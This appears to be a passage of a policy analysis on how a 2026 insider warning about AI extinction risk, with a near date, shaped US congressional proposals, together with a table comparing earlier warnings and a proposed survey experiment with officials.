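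Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a national emergency and might become smarter than people "in the very near future". He said he would reintroduce his superintelligence ban in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. He conceded that his critics might be right that AI would develop safely, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." This argument applies whenever disaster might come, as long as there is a serious chance of it.

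Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January will lapse. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to put into law or whether federal rules should override state ones. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a Trump veto, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 from House Republicans and 11 from Senate Republicans.

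### What the near date contributed

Attention surged after the warning, but the main bills already existed and no federal law resulted. The warning's near date could therefore have caused much of the attention but little of the legislation. It best explains the proposals that make sense only if waiting is dangerous, such as Luna's proposed special session and Van Hollen's call for urgent talks with China. The House still went on its break as planned.

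Coxon's date also came with several other possible causes. The table compares his warning with three earlier ones.

| Warning | From people at AI companies | Near date | After the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on AI Risk*, 2023 | Yes, among others | No | No |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | No, but one author had worked at OpenAI | Yes | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
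| Coxon and Hubinger, September 2026 | Yes, one of whom had just resigned | Yes | Yes |

*AI 2027* gave an early date, but it did not end the years of limited action in Congress, so a date is evidently not enough on its own. Many more insiders backed the July statement than backed Coxon, and it appeared just a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but it did not produce a comparable rush of proposals. This suggests that Coxon's post added something, which may have been the date, but he had also quit his job, accused two companies by name and said plainly that everyone might die. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by the *Journal*, emphasised that Coxon was a researcher, saying that most politicians had never heard from one before.

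The incidents gave lawmakers a reason to act whether or not they believed any forecast. Security experts told Hall, for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents already on record justified tighter oversight, not panic. Hawley, Blumenthal, Gottheimer and Lawler all referred to the break-in. The newsletter writer Alberto suggests in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the call for a slowdown was also well received because Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead of China that the United States could risk one.

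The coming elections probably mattered too. Hawley, Blumenthal, Cruz and Van Hollen were not up for re-election in November, but control of Congress was at stake, and they may have wanted to help their parties.

An experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers could show officials versions of Coxon's post that differ in whether they give a date, say the author worked at an AI company, or mention the break-in. This would require eight versions, but each comparison could use the whole sample. With 504 officials, the number Hatz and colleagues surveyed in 2023, about half would see a date. A sample that size could reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points in support for a bill, but not a small one. Menon and Zhang's results on job losses suggest that the effect of a date may well be small.

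The researchers should also ask for something that takes more effort than giving an opinion, such as an hour for a briefing, since officials can easily say they are concerned. They could measure the role of elections by following the same members of Congress into 2027, when their next campaigns will be further away while Coxon's deadline will be closer. If lawmakers lose interest after a few months without a serious incident, the break-ins probably influenced them more than the deadline did.
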